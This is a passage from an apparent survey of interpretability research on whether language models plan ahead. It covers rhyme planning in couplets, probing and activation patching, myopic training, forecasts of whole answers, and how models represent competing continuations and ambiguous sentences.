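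In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced part of how this representation affects the words of the second line. They chose points in four couplets where the steered and unsteered versions diverge, such as where one has "every trick" and the other has "sun and rain". Copying the outputs of two attention heads from the steered run into the unsteered one reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering's effect on the logits. These heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line. But they make a large difference only at certain points, usually toward the end of the line, so the rhyme seems to have little influence on the opening words.

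### A rhyme at the line break that most models don't use

Ma and Rui examined the line break more closely in fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, first with probes and then with patching.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for the probes, and each model under study wrote its own second line to follow each first line. Each linear probe predicted the last word of the model's line from the activation at one layer and one position. Ma and Rui trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on the other 200.

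In ordinary text, a similar probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone. In the couplets, the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break, but probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately. They also did better than probes at the first token of the second line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. This gap in accuracy, measured at the layer where it was largest, grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion one. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was clear in the largest models but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters.

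This information is not necessarily a plan. If the line break holds a copy of "fright", a probe can learn to predict "night" as a likely rhyme, whether or not the model has chosen it. Attention heads may also move information about the previous word to the line break without any later component using it.

Ma and Rui tested this by patching activations between five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first lines were "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and both prompts then gave the start of the second line, "and hoped that". Ma and Rui replaced the activation at one position and layer in the "fright" prompt with the one from the "fear" prompt. They sampled 20 completions for each pair and counted a completion as redirected if it rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

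In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of the lines. The 95% interval is wide (48 to 78%) because there were only five prompt pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40 to 90%. The information that determines the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, which Ma and Rui call a handoff.

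No other model in the study did this. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word remained effective far beyond the depth where it stopped working in Gemma. To make sure that testing one layer at a time had not hidden an effect, Ma and Rui also patched all layers at once:

| Model | Lines redirected by patching the last word | Lines redirected by patching the line break |
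|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The steering results showed the same pattern. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of Gemma 3 27B's lines across layers 30 to 40, but hardly ever in the other two large models.

Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B. Tokenization doesn't explain it either. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one, but the smaller Gemma 3 models tokenize the text the same way as the 27B model and have no handoff.

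### The heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui traced the handoff to a few attention heads. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word of the first line. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 put at least 95% of their attention on that word. The five highest-ranked heads are all in these two layers, and together they redirected 46% of the rhymes in the patching experiment described earlier.

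Path patching through these five heads redirected 57% of the lines, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the entire activation at the best layer. The 90% figure is imprecise because there were so few prompt pairs, and its interval extends above 100%.

Adding more heads weakened the intervention, which redirected 47% of lines with ten heads and 32% with fifteen. Intervening on randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did intervening on the feed-forward parts at the line break. So a small group of heads copies the information from the rhyme word to the line break.

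Copying the sound of a word to a new position doesn't amount to planning. Ma and Rui scored only whether the final word rhymed, and they acknowledge that the information at the line break might influence the model only when a patch puts it there. Maar and colleagues found that steering Gemma 3 27B at the line break affected the middle of the next line about as much as steering at the last word before it. They also blocked attention to one or both positions in unsteered runs. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked and still did well when only one was, but its lines led to their rhymes most reliably when it could attend to both. The line break therefore seems to contribute in normal use, along with the word before it.

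### Models that keep consulting the first rhyme word

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes can decode the rhyme at the line break, but patching the activation there doesn't change the rhyme. That activation could still play a small role as a backup, because the original rhyme word was still available in these experiments and might have outweighed the patch. Even so, anyone relying on the probes alone would have wrongly concluded that these models plan the rhyme at the line break.

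It would also be wrong to conclude that they don't plan, because a model can plan without storing anything at the line break. It could use the sound of "fright" to choose every word in the second line, whereas a model that improvises might not use it until the line was almost over. Patching the last word of the first line can't distinguish these cases. In the earliest layers, it amounts to editing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme will then rhyme with the new word.

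*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives more direct evidence of when Qwen3 uses the first line. It traces circuits in five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the larger ones, there is little sign of a planned rhyme when the second line begins. A few tokens before that line ends, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active. They make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and bring its rhyme features forward. The rhyme features then stay active until the model produces a rhyme.

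Near the start of the second line, strengthening the features for an approaching line end made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Weakening the features removed most rhymes. This looks much like improvisation, with the search for a rhyme starting shortly before the line ends.

Hanna and Ameisen also replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model normally rhymed around 60% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line changed too. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the steered model complete each. It reached the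 new rhyme about equally often from either, so the altered words didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the original ones.

The 14-billion-parameter model showed exceptions in a small minority of couplets, where a feature for a particular word was active shortly before the model wrote it. For example, a "night" feature was active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen regard these as possible cases of planning over a short phrase. Steering the model with such features while it wrote prose sometimes produced whole phrases that fit the word.

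### What each team counts as planning

A smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, gave a different result on the carrot couplet, which it completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for a feature that represented a later word. They required that suppressing the feature change the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the line. They found no such feature. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to produce that word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

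The teams set different requirements, which explains much of the apparent disagreement:

| Study | What it requires | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for a later word that affect both the ending and the words before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans in some poems, with planned words found in about half |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line makes its rhyme more likely than chance | All 23 models plan to some degree |
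| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activation at a position redirects the rhyme | Only Gemma 3 27B has such a site at the line break |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes the later word and also a context that prepares for it | Qwen3 plans forward, with little backward planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature for one specific later word changes the next word and the path to the later one | Gemma 2 2B improvises the carrot couplet |

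Although Maar and colleagues used different prompts from Ma and Rui, both studies found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B but not in the Qwen3 and Llama models they tested. The only other model that Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break was Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

The papers disagree more sharply about backward planning in Qwen3. Maar and colleagues found it in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found no strong sign of it in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues' test is easier to pass, because any rise above chance counts and a model gets some credit for ending the line at a convenient word. Hanna and Ameisen's test could miss a real effect, because their rule for identifying rhyme features missed many of them, so their steering probably changed only part of the model's representation of the rhyme.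 Both results would make sense if these models adjusted their lines slightly toward a rhyme, mostly near the end of the line. Maar and colleagues also report that planning is weaker in smaller models.

The result for Gemma 2 2B comes from a single couplet and depends on a definition of planning that requires a specific word. A model can prepare for a rhyme with "grab it" without having selected "habit". Gemma's circuit contained features for sounds such as "et", which would not count as planning under that definition even if they influenced the whole line.

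Claude may also differ from the open models in planning a specific word rather than a rhyme sound. Lindsey and colleagues could make Claude end a line on the word "rabbit". When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering between rhyme families worked better. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models, but their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Ma and Rui's experiments on Llama 3.1 70B tested only whether the rhyme changed.

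## How far ahead models represent their own text

Most text, unlike a rhyming couplet, doesn't single out one later word for the model to prepare. Researchers have therefore also studied how much of its upcoming text a model represents when it writes stories, answers, code or ordinary prose, and whether training encourages it to represent anything beyond the next token.

### How training could produce foresight

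Pretraining scores each position only on its next token, but an activation can also affect every later loss, because later positions read from it. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $h_i$ is an activation at position $i$, its effect on the total loss $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i} = \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}$$

This quantity is a gradient, the change in the loss per unit change in the activation. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total loss. Suppose that raising one number in the residual stream at "thanks" would raise the loss there by 0.1 but lower the losses at later tokens by a total of 0.3. The total loss would fall by 0.2, so training pushes the number up, even though the model then predicts the word after "thanks" slightly less well.

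Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two reasons why a model's activations at one position might contain information that is useful at later positions. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later. With breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later. For example, identifying a sentence as a farewell helps predict the next word and many words after it. Earlier activations contain useful information in both cases, so finding it there can't show which explanation is right.

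### Training without regard for later tokens

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models with every term for a later position removed from the sum. In this "myopic" training, attention heads still read earlier activations, but losses at later positions no longer affect what those activations contain. If myopic models do worse than ordinary ones, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

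The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x$ and a flag. It has to output $x$ if the flag is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers if the flag is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but it can compute one sine as each number arrives and add up the stored values when it needs them. Each sine is useful only for outputs at later positions.

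In one version, the flag was on at only 1% of positions, so the model never needed about 90% of the sines. Ordinary training still produced a model that computed them, with an error score of 0.096. The myopic model scored 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Linear probes also found each sine in the ordinary models' activations after the first layer. Since $\sin(10x)$ has almost no linear relationship to $x$, the probes could not have computed it from $x$.

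Results for language were very different. The researchers trained GPT-2 small from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 when it could not attend to earlier positions at all. Myopic training therefore preserved 94% of the benefit of attention, which favors breadcrumbs. The researchers also trained a model that took its earlier activations from a frozen copy of the ordinary model, so each position only had to help predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model, so preparing for later tokens makes ordinary GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next one.

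In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though even the largest of these models is small by current standards. The models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, and some of their pre-caching may have survived the myopic phase, so the experiment could understate the gap.

Pre-caching also doesn't require the model to represent any later word. A stored sine is a value for computing a future output, and the model may never use it. Showing that activations contain the coming text itself requires reading those activations.

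### Reading later tokens from one activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover several upcoming tokens from a single activation of GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". They took the activation at "in", where the model is about to produce "New", and tested whether they could also recover "York" and "City" from it.

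"Future Lens" tested how well a single activation in GPT-J can be used to predict tokens beyond the next one. One method used linear maps from the activation to the model's later predictions. Another copied the activation into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let GPT-J continue from there. Replacing the words of that prompt with ten trained vectors worked best, identifying the token after the next one with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on which tokens tend to follow each other. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read in the last layer.

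The test favored predictable text because it included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J's confidence in that token was at least 90%, and 26% where it was below 30%. The trained prompt was also followed by the real tokens in between, so GPT-J had "New" in its input when it had to produce "York". The linear maps, which used only the activation, were correct about 25% of the time at the layer where the trained prompt did best.

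Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text, as a comparison for their couplets, and the results suggest that larger models represent their text only a short distance ahead. They counted a probe as correct if the actual token was among its top five guesses. In all three large models tested, accuracy fell steadily with distance and was no better than the word-frequency baseline at eight tokens. The probes may have missed a weak signal, because they were trained on only 1,000 passages and would not have detected information in a nonlinear form.

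### Forecasting a whole answer

A probe may predict later tokens accurately even when the model hasn't planned them, because activations summarize the text so far, which is often enough to guess what comes next. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, although producing them requires no plan. A fair test would therefore compare the probe with a predictor that sees the same text but not the model's activations. Ma and Rui compared their probes with token frequencies, a much easier baseline to beat. This doesn't weaken their result at eight tokens, where the probes failed to beat even that baseline.

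Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small nonlinear probes to predict properties of a model's entire answer from its activations on the prompt, before it had produced any text. The probes predicted how long the answer would be, how many steps a math solution would take, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They also predicted whether an answer would be correct and whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly.

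The probes worked on four families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They did better than random guessing on the tasks with fixed categories, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the real values. Within a model family, the probes usually did better on larger models. In tests on stories and medical questions, they were more accurate at the beginning and end of an answer than in the middle.

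Random guessing is a weak baseline here because anyone reading the prompt could often tell roughly how long the response would be. The answer to "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" is likely to be long, and a complicated math problem needs more steps than a simple one. Probes trained on one set of math problems also worked on another, though less well. Quirks of a single dataset are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a probe that detected only the difficulty of a problem would also work across datasets.

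Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens. The probes' predictions were much more accurate than these estimates, which the researchers take as a sign that the activations contain more about the answer than the models can state. But a model may be bad at counting tokens for other reasons. Its failure to state a number also doesn't show that it uses the information the probe found, and the researchers leave the question of whether it does to future work.

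Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the story task, giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced an animal. On Llama 3 8B, their probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting which of four animals would appear, roughly matching the original results. They then replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and in most cases the animal did not change.

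The result shows that the information the probe decoded at the last token had little influence on the choice. It doesn't exclude a plan spread over several positions, because the rest of the prompt was still intact and the models could have inferred the original animal again from the first sentence. The stories also showed no sign that earlier words were chosen to fit the animal. One continues with "a small, curious fox", and both adjectives would suit almost any animal.

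### Measuring shared information

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid probes because a probe can learn to work out the answer itself. They measure the mutual information between the whole prompt's activations, in every layer but the last, and the final-layer activation at a later token, which determines the model's prediction there. Mutual information is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

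Activations are too large and detailed for a direct calculation, so the researchers first compress them. An encoder network turns each set of activations into a vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which serves as a code. Training improves how closely a decoder can reconstruct the original activations from the code. The encoder never receives later tokens as labels, so it can't learn to predict them the way a probe would.

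The researchers then run the model on many examples and count how often each prompt code $a$ occurs with each later code $b$. The proportions give the mutual information:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose there are two prompt codes and two later codes, all equally common. If each prompt code always occurs with its own later code, two pairs have a probability of 0.5 each, and the result is 1 bit. If the codes are unrelated, all four pairs have a probability of 0.25, and the result is 0. If the matching pairs have a probability of 0.4 each and the others 0.1 each, the result is about 0.28 bits. The researchers then divide each value by the largest in the comparison, because the number of bits depends on how many codes they allow.

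They trained their own small transformers on two tasks. In one, the model continued strings generated by an artificial grammar. The shared information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens into the continuation. In the other, the model received a graph's connections in random order and had to find a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For example, given "5 8, 1 5, 8 2", the path from 1 to 2 is "1 5 8 2". The shared information stayed high along the path. On short paths with two intermediate points, it was higher for the second point than for the first, and the researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

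The difference between the tasks makes sense because the grammar's local rules largely determine each token and leave many continuations open, so later tokens depend on choices the model hasn't made yet. In the path task, a model can't reliably choose the first step without computing where it leads, and the prompt allows few correct paths.

That last fact also allows an explanation without foresight. If the prompt nearly fixes the path, its activations will share information with later states even if the model searches the graph again at every step. The horizon results alone can't rule this out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning, and they did not alter any activations. The results do show that how far ahead the prompt's activations are informative depends on the task, so no single number of tokens can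 describe a model's horizon.

### When early plans are poor

A model's internal forecast may also change as it writes. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. They collected 69 such sequences per model, each with a different starting number. They then used linear regression to try to predict a later guess from an earlier activation.

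Near the beginning, activations predicted the number eight tokens ahead poorly. As the model's own guesses accumulated, the share of variation that the regression explained rose to nearly 80% for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen. Yan and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation, in which a model combines general expectations about such sequences with evidence from the prompt. On this account, general expectations dominate at first because text written by people is less familiar to the model than its own text. The plan shifts as more of the model's own text appears, and eventually stabilizes.

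A simpler explanation is that the sequences became regular. The models always chose the most probable token, which may have led them into a repeating pattern. Later numbers could then be predicted from those already written, and the regression would succeed without the model planning any more than before. Comparing it with a regression on the recent numbers alone would test this. Overfitting is also a concern, with only 69 sequences and thousands of values per activation, though it would affect early positions too.

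A second experiment tested whether early answers are biased. The researchers gave the models 64 numbers from a bell curve and had them continue the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When the researchers gave it 64 numbers it had generated itself, its first number averaged 9.4. But at a mean of −30, Llama's first number moved slightly further from the true mean, and Qwen's first number did not differ significantly between the two conditions at any of the seven means tested. This experiment measured only outputs, so the evidence for a change of plan inside the models remains indirect.

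### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, so a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" needs some information about "accountant" to choose "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on several hundred such descriptions. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Performance improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it.

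In a similar task, models had to say how many animals remained. If four of five dogs left, the sentence should continue "there is 1". Small models often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use its result to choose the verb. Models with at least 8 billion parameters chose the right verb every time. A Spanish version, in which the noun's gender determines the article, worked less well, and the researchers found few features for the planned nouns.

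On the "a" or "an" task, the researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and strengthened other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made the models less likely to choose "an". Boosting those features to five times their usual strength corrected many failures, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither switching off nor boosting the planned word's features made much difference when the right answer was "a", which the models favored anyway.

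The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than through direct overlap between their direction and the output direction for that token. When the researchers changed these features while keeping all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

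The text's predictability can't explain these results, because the prompt stayed the same and only the features changed. The results are among the clearest evidence of planning outside verse, but the planned word comes just one token after the article. In the prose-steering experiment from the last section, even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent sentences that contained the intended word and led up to it with suitable words.

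Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it one task at a time and only once simpler methods no longer reduce the loss. Pretraining may also do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the correct "an" in the training text, so the mistake does not make the rest of the sentence harder to predict. Reinforcement learning might encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own output.

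### Planning in computer code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning over longer distances in code. They required a feature whose direction, passed through the unembedding, ranks a later token near the top. As in their couplet experiment, suppressing the feature also had to make that token disappear. They excluded cases where the token was already in the prompt, since the model might only be copying it, and cases where suppression produced nonsense.

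They applied this to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B could solve. By these criteria, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. The other 36 received neither label. In one task, the model had to write code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature for the later "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the finished code failed its test.

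These cases are weaker evidence than the choice between "a" and "an". Once the model closes the bracket, there is no place for the "1", so any feature that helps produce the comma could meet the requirement of removing the "1". Digits are also common, and a feature may promote "1" for reasons unrelated to the sorting rule.

In a clearer example of the problem, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, whose formula contains $n + 2$, and the researchers traced its plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. But the prompt opens with a general instruction to write a function to find something, and "find" comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the activation at "find" can't contain a plan for that formula. Suppressing that activation may still change the code, but for some other reason.

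Before instruction tuning, the base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that the base model could already plan and that instruction tuning helped it select the right target.

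## Competing candidate continuations

Every forward pass of a language model ends with a probability for each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are only for the next token, so they aren't evidence that the model internally represents several longer continuations, or two interpretations of the text it has already received.

Suppose a model gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each after "At the fork, the hikers turned". A table of how often each word follows "turned" could produce the same probabilities, even though it contains nothing about where either road leads. A model can also give one next token nearly all the probability while several longer continuations remain possible. In the path-finding task of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, every path starts at node 1. In one example, "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2" are both correct, so the model can give the token "1" nearly all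 the probability without having selected a path.

The text so far can also have competing readings. In "After the woman drank the water", the water may be what she drank, or it may begin a new clause, as in "After the woman drank the water was all gone". A model's word probabilities don't always reveal such an ambiguity. In an example from *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022), distances between GPT-2's internal states showed that the verb "lit" was ambiguous, but the probability of the next word, "by", did not.

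### A remembered fact against the prompt

The simplest competition is between two single tokens. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. GPT-2 small preferred the copied word in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

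The researchers tracked both candidates through the network by applying the logit lens to the residual stream at the last token. On average, both candidates' logits rose steadily from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, and the copied word pulled ahead after the fifth of the twelve layers. The attention heads contributed more to this gap than the feed-forward parts did.

Two heads in the last two layers favored the factual answer, "Apple", by attending to "Google" in the prompt and lowering its logit rather than by raising the logit of "Apple". As a toy example of how this can decide the answer, suppose the rest of the network gives "Google" a logit of 15 and "Apple" a logit of 12, and the two heads subtract 1 from "Google". "Google" still leads by 2, which makes it about 7 times as likely as "Apple". If the heads were five times as strong, they would subtract 5, and "Apple"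 would lead by 2 with its own logit still at 12.

Ortu and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 by multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by five. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. Removing the two heads lowered the share to 0.65%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found that they depend heavily on the prompts. Even without the false statement, GPT-2 ranked the true answer first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so the original tests may often have used facts that the model recalled poorly. On prompts that passed this check, strengthening the two heads raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. But rewording the second sentence as a question, "What company developed iPhone?", raised the share to 50% without any intervention. Much of the copied word's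 advantage therefore came from the repeated wording.

The question prompts are also good evidence that the two heads suppress the copied word rather than promote the fact. Strengthening the heads cut copied answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. In the remaining cases, of which there were more than 1,300, the model gave some other answer.

The original study also found that GPT-2's early layers hold the fact at the position of the sentence's subject. However, over half of the prompts were about cars and computers, where a product's name usually contains its maker's, as in "Honda Aviator". In other fields, Dotsinski and colleagues found little sign of the fact at that position, and strengthening the same heads usually left the copied word ahead of the factual one.

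Changing the most influential heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The model may use more heads for this, or the logit lens may have failed to identify the right ones.

### Questions with several right answers

A model that lists several answers must also avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. The logit lens suggested that at every step the models raise the logits of all the answers and then lower the logits of those already listed, rather than using different attention heads to retrieve a different answer each time.

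Suppose a model has listed "Beijing" as a city in China and is about to add "Shanghai". In the middle layers, attention heads copy information about China to the last token. The feed-forward parts then raise the logits of "Beijing", "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou". From about layer 28 of 32, attention heads attend to "Beijing" in the list and lower its logit, and the feed-forward parts lower it further.

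The researchers also blocked the last token's attention to the earlier answers. This made the feed-forward parts suppress "Beijing" less, as expected, but also promote the new answers less. A model therefore uses earlier answers to find new ones as well as to avoid repetition.

The logit lens shows only what a component adds directly to the logits, so it can miss effects that pass through later layers. Yan and Jia also analyzed only lists in which all three answers were correct. The models produced such lists for about 70% of the countries but only 10 to 15% of the artists and actors.

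A model that raises "Guangzhou" before the list begins hasn't necessarily planned it as the third answer. All three cities answer the same question, so recalling what is in China can raise them together without representing their order. The cities are candidates for the next token rather than longer continuations.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

Garden-path sentences lead readers to a reading that later words rule out. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied whether Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B represent both readings while the sentence is still ambiguous. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was" if "the bill" begins the main clause.

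Hanna and Mueller looked for sparse autoencoder features that affect the difference between the probabilities of these two continuations. In Pythia, they found 65 influential features for this type of sentence and 155 for sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there or continue with "was". Some features responded to grammatical roles, such as the object of a verb, and others to particular words, such as "the". Most of the active features supported one reading and some supported the other, so they concluded that the models give weight to both readings at once.

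Part of this result follows from the method, because ranking features by their effect on the difference between two probabilities will almost always turn up some that raise it and some that lower it. The grammatical features are better evidence because their content matches the readings, whereas a feature for "the" might favor "was" for unrelated reasons. The selected features also reproduced the model's preferences poorly, scoring 3.48 for the politician sentences and 0.20 for the guitarist sentences on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

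Other evidence comes from outputs. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) describes an experiment that sampled many completions of ambiguous openings and counted how many fit each reading. More than one reading appeared, and adding words that resolved the ambiguity often shifted the completions toward the correct reading. The state at the end of the prompt therefore leaves several readings open, but the model might settle on one only as it writes each completion.

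Language models also show much smaller garden-path effects than people do. Researchers measure these effects in people by how much reading slows down, and in models by surprisal, which is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. Models might show small effects because they keep both readings available. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tests this with grammar-based networks that keep an explicit list of possible parses, or grammatical analyses. Shortening the list made the effects larger, but even when the researchers forced the networks to follow the wrong parse, the predicted effects were orders of magnitude smaller than those in people. These networks are not transformers, but the result suggests that low surprisal is weak evidence that a model keeps both readings.

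It is less clear what happens to the wrong reading once the sentence has ruled it out. When Hanna and Mueller asked follow-up questions about the sentences, the models answered without reusing the earlier grammatical features or forming new ones that corrected the first reading. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) argues that the models nevertheless retain some trace of the rejected reading.

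### Two countries in one embedding

Researchers can't easily adjust a natural ambiguity by degrees, so one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used an artificial one. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, the researchers replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

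If B is France and A is China, $\alpha = 0$ gives pure France, $\alpha = 1$ gives pure China, and $\alpha = 0.4$ gives a mixture that is 40% China. The researchers used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and recorded the activation $h_\ell(\alpha)$ at the mixed token in every layer. They then measured how far it had moved along the line from the pure France activation to the pure China one:

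$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure France and 1 for pure China in every layer. In the early layers, it roughly followed the mixture, so 40% China would give a share of about 0.4. From a little over a third of the way through the model, where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of $\alpha$. If the switch came at 0.5, a mixture with 40% China would give a share near 0 and one with 60% a share near 1. Even the most evenly balanced inputs mostly ended up close to one country or the other, depending on the sentence.

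The J-lens results were similar. After the first few layers, the J-lens ranked the country highly when the input was unambiguous, but ranked neither country highly for balanced mixtures. By the depth where the switch became sharp, it ranked one of the two countries highly even for balanced mixtures. The part of the activation along the two J-lens directions became sharply divided somewhat earlier than the activation as a whole.

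Artificial inputs let researchers control precisely how strong each alternative is, and in this experiment later layers amplified small differences instead of preserving the blend. But no real token has a mixed embedding, so the model never handled one in training, and the layers may be moving an unfamiliar vector toward the nearest familiar one. The model could handle a real ambiguity differently, such as "Georgia", which can mean a country or an American state. Keeping both meanings available until the context settles which is meant would help the model predict the text. The measure also covers only the line between the two countries' representations, so other directions could still hold information about the weaker alternative. And since the experiment concerns the meaning of an input word, it doesn't show when a model settles on a continuation.

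### Correct paths that the model does not take

The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude's couplet show that a model can represent two candidate endings at once. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain information about a whole continuation it could have written but didn't. Each graph in their path-finding task had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy that shared no nodes with them. For the graphs that the model solved, they measured the mutual information between the prompt's activations and the unused correct path. They divided this by the mutual information between the activations and the decoy.

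A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations were equally informative about both. On four-node paths, the ratio was 7.60 for a model trained to predict one token at a time and 6.29 for one trained to predict several. On six-node paths, the ratios fell to 1.45 and 1.82. The model trained to predict several tokens had the higher ratio on these longer paths and also solved more of them, 85% compared with 60%.

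The activations therefore distinguish an unused correct path from a wrong one, but the model may not have worked out both correct paths. A state that records which nodes connect to the goal would carry information about both, even if the model had followed only one.

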